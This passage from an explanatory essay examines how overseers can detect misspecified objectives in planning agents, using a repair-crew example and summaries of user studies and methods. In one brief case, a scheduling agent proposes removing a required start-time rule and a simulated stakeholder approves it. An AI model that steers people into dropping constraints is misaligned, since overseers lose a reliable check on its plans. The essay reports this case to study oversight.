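|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| 68 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 75 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 82 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 90 | 22 | 0 | 11 |

Every value from 68 to 82 fits equally well. A different measure, the number of yes-or-no choices a value predicts wrongly, favours a value below 68 for the same two decisions. Any value below 68 predicts the first day correctly and gets three choices wrong on the second, while a value above 82 predicts the second day correctly but gets all four choices wrong on the first.

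Chan and colleagues review both kinds of measure. With enough data, measuring the distance between predicted and actual decisions can identify the right values, but only under certain conditions. One such condition is a strictly curved objective, which the crew's problem doesn't have. Measuring the shortfall in value lacks that guarantee but is often much easier to compute. The choice is therefore partly one of convenience, so an overseer should be wary of a single inferred number.

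A poor fit can be informative. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues list three reasons for one: the decision-maker settled for less than the best plan, the data contain errors, or the true objective isn't among the candidates. The third reason is the one to look for here. Perhaps the dispatcher went to the hospital on the 14-hour day because its backup generator had just failed a test, and the formulation has no way to represent that fact.

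### Testing cases where two objectives disagree

An objective can be wrong and still give the right plan on most days. Compare the crew's current objective with the version that adds a penalty of 30 for omitting the hospital. For whole-hour days from 6 to 16 hours, the two objectives choose the same jobs on eight of the eleven. They disagree only on these:

| Hours | Best plan now | Best plan with the penalty |
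|---|---|---|
| 9 | One office and the school | Hospital |
| 10 | Both offices | Hospital and school |
| 14 | Both offices and the school | Hospital and one office |

Someone who checked the agent's plans on 11-, 12- and 13-hour days would approve all of them and learn nothing about the hospital's value. It is better to write down the suspected objective and the intended one, solve both over a range of data, and ask people to compare the plans where they differ. People will probably judge more fairly if they don't know which objective produced which plan. Their answers can also guide the next question, as in the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), where the program updated its estimate of what a person wanted after every response.

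Another kind of test doesn't need a second objective. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) change the numbers in a request and check whether the best value responds as it should. For example, having more of a resource can't make the best plan worse. If raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsens the result, the formulation must contain an error, even if nobody knows the correct formulation.

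Their tests raised no false alarms on correct formulations. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of the same formulations because it required the result to move by at least 5% when a number changed a lot. A correct result sometimes doesn't move. For example, the crew's total is the same with 12 hours as with 13. The new tests detected 56.1% of the planted errors of the main kinds, and 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged.

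These tests can detect errors in translating the request into a formulation, but not a request for the wrong thing. The crew's formulation would pass because it uses every number as the requester intended.

### Whether people notice the wrong priorities

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice that a robot has the wrong priorities. The robot had to deliver a package while limiting its travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas. Participants received a set of priorities expressed as costs, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best for those priorities. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the rest.

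All participants saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw explanations with up to three alternative routes. To find each alternative, the program looked for the best route that noticeably improved one of the three concerns. The explanation listed what the robot would gain and lose by taking that route, and stated that the gain was "not worth" the loss. An equivalent for the crew would be: "I could repair the hospital's generator by going to the hospital and the school. This would lower the total by 2. I decided that the repair was not worth the loss."

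The results cover 297 judgments by 99 people. With explanations, the odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high. When the robot had the wrong priorities, the odds were 0.36 times as high as when it had the right ones. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 3.8 times the odds doesn't mean 3.8 times as many correct answers. For a typical participant and question, the published model implies roughly these chances of being right:

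| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot had the right priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot had the wrong priorities | 44% | 75% |

The explanations helped a great deal, including when the objective was wrong. But people who saw an explanation of a misaligned plan still misjudged it about a quarter of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4, explanations raised average confidence from about 2.8 to 3.2, and confidence was almost the same whether the robot's priorities were right or wrong. An overseer's confidence that a plan reflects the right priorities is therefore weak evidence that it does.

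The task was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants had exact costs for everything that mattered and could use a calculator. In real oversight, few people could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid disturbing a private office.

### When nobody wrote the objective down

The overseer can read the crew's objective. If an AI system learned its objective from demonstrations or human ratings, that objective may exist only as a neural network that assigns scores, which can't be read in the same way. People then have to work out the objective from the system's behaviour, which they find difficult.

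*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) showed participants sample responses and asked them to pick the underlying objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when a program had chosen the samples to illustrate the objective, and 25.5% of the time with a random baseline, about the same as guessing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested several ways of explaining an agent that had learned to pursue goals such as eating dots, surviving or losing a life. With two of the methods, participants did little better than chance on three of the goals and were right only about 50% of the time on their best goal. With another method, they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one, which is worse for an overseer than being unsure.

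*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses contrasts to explain a learned reward function directly. The method takes a short stretch of behaviour, generates an alternative that starts from the same situation, and shows the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a reader can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving. One pair isn't enough to be sure, since the penalty might be for getting close to the other lane.

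They tried this with a reward function learned for a simulated burning building, in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second neural network stood in for a human reader. Trained on 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards for behaviour it hadn't seen. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so it failed to capture much of the reward function. It seemed to learn the most from pairs with a large difference in reward. No people took part, and people can't compare dozens of features at once as a network can, so a human reader might need shorter and simpler pairs.

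### Asking people what is missing

An agent can also ask about the parts of the objective it is unsure of. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. If the distance a person keeps from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. Their method looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

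Twelve people tried three versions of this with a real robot arm. The robot asked for more demonstrations in the first version, showed what it had learned so far before asking in the second, and named the uncertain feature in the third. Only the third version improved the learned objective on average, by about 2% of the range between the worst and best behaviour in the test set. The other two made it slightly worse. People who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature that needed correcting, which suggests that seeing a bad plan isn't enough to diagnose the objective behind it.

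The improvement also depended on the program giving the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about the feature the robot had named. Without this weighting, the explanation group did about as badly as the others. The researchers had also arranged for the robot to name the right feature every time, which a real robot wouldn't always do. Participants didn't find the task any less work with explanations, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot's attempt and hearing the explanation.

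Even a well-aimed question may not help if the person misunderstands the situation. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants an agent to press the switch that leads to a safe state but has confused it with the switch that leads to an unsafe one. Any objective that looks right to the supervisor will make the agent press the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore treat an objective as misspecified if an optimal plan for it can violate what the person expected to happen, and they try to recover those expectations instead of a single "true" objective.

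The same thing can happen with the crew. Suppose the dispatcher approves a value of 66 for the hospital repair, mistakenly believing that it takes five hours. In the dispatcher's version of the problem, every best plan for a ten-hour day includes the hospital and none includes the school, but the real best plan is still the two offices.

With their method, the agent looks for what all the best plans in the person's version have in common and treats it as a list of possible expectations. Here the list would be "do the hospital" and "avoid the school". The agent then looks for a real plan that meets all of them, and asks questions only if it can't find one. Sending the crew to the hospital alone meets both, so the agent wouldn't ask anything, and the crew would be idle for four hours. The agent could do better by asking whether the crew has to avoid the school. If the dispatcher says no, the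 total rises from 66 to 98.

On five kinds of simulated grid, the method needed between 1 and 14 questions on average and guaranteed that the final plan met every expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, which used no questions, typically produced plans that violated between one and six expectations. But the researchers gave their method an exact description of the simulated person's beliefs, and the answers to its questions were always correct.

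People may also discover what they want only when they see a plan, as Drossman and colleagues' simulated stakeholders did with school timetables. Even when the researchers told the stakeholders to share everything at the start, the agent found their best schedule in only 26.3% of cases after one exchange, compared with 65.1% after a full conversation. The agent also did better when stakeholders knew what was wrong with a schedule. Among those who spoke in vague terms, it succeeded in 69.7% of conversations if they knew which of their goals a schedule missed, and in 44.0% if they knew only whether the schedule was ideal.

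These simulated stakeholders had a tool that evaluated each schedule against their hidden preferences, which no real overseer has. Even with this tool, their approval wasn't a reliable check. In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The simulated stakeholder agreed, and the agent removed the rule that one of the schools had to have a start time.

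### Effects that the objective leaves out

An explanation computed from a formulation can't include anything the formulation omits. A complete explanation of Dantzig's second diet would have covered fullness, calories and the required nutrients, but not salt. He learned about the salt by tasting the bouillon. Similarly, the robot's explanations in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues compared only travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, so a participant who also worried about noise would have found nothing about it.

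People often leave effects out of an objective for understandable reasons. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that someone who doesn't believe a robot could jump as high as the table may not tell it to keep off. Similarly, the doctor assumed that nobody would eat 200 bouillon cubes.

An overseer needs evidence from outside the solver to find omissions of this kind. They can get it by asking the people affected what happened after similar decisions, and by trying a plan on a small scale before using it widely. If a hospital had to move patients the last time the crew skipped it, the objective should account for that, but rerunning the solver would never have revealed the omission.

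### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Even if the objective includes everything that matters, its numbers are usually estimates. A solver chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, and a plan is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. The chosen plan therefore tends to be worse than estimated, even when the estimates are right on average. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*.

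Suppose the plan with the two offices is really worth 100 and the plan with the hospital and the school is really worth 98, but each plan's estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The errors are independent, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Estimate for the two offices | Estimate for the hospital and the school | Chosen plan | Its real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 108 | Two offices | 100 |
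| 110 | 88 | Two offices | 100 |
| 90 | 108 | Hospital and school | 98 |
| 90 | 88 | Two offices | 100 |

The chosen plan has an average estimate of 104.5 and an average real value of 99.5, so its value is overstated by 5. The overstatement grows with the number of plans. With ten equally good plans and errors of the same size, the chosen plan's value would be overstated by almost the full 10. Dantzig had more than 500 foods to choose from, and the optimizer immediately chose the one with a badly wrong figure.

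Contrastive explanations are distorted even more. In the four cases above, the chosen plan appears to beat the other by an average of 11 points, but its real advantage averages only 1. An overseer who reads the chosen plan's estimated advantage over a foil as a value judgment could conclude that the hospital visit would lose many points when it would lose almost none. Before relying on that estimate, it is worth re-estimating the important numbers for both plans from new data. Over time, the overseer can also compare plans' predicted and actual results and reduce future estimates accordingly.

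### When a true explanation persuades people of the wrong thing

The hospital's manager could receive a completely faithful explanation of the crew's plan, including the totals of 100 and 98, the reason an office doesn't fit beside the hospital job, and a proof that no better plan exists. All of this would be correct for a hospital value of 66, but someone may have guessed that value in a few seconds. The care in the rest of the explanation could easily make the guess seem just as well founded.

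In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, the confidence that people gained from explanations came with better judgment, but they knew exactly which priorities to apply. An overseer who has only a vague idea of the right priorities might gain the confidence without the better judgment, though the study didn't test this.

One precaution is to present the value as someone's decision: "This plan treats the hospital's generator as worth about 1.3 office repairs. The agent estimated this figure, and nobody has approved it." Another is to ask the overseer for a judgment before showing the plan or its explanation. If the overseer says the generator is worth two office repairs, its value should be 100 instead of 66, and the hospital and school would then beat the two offices by 132 to 100.
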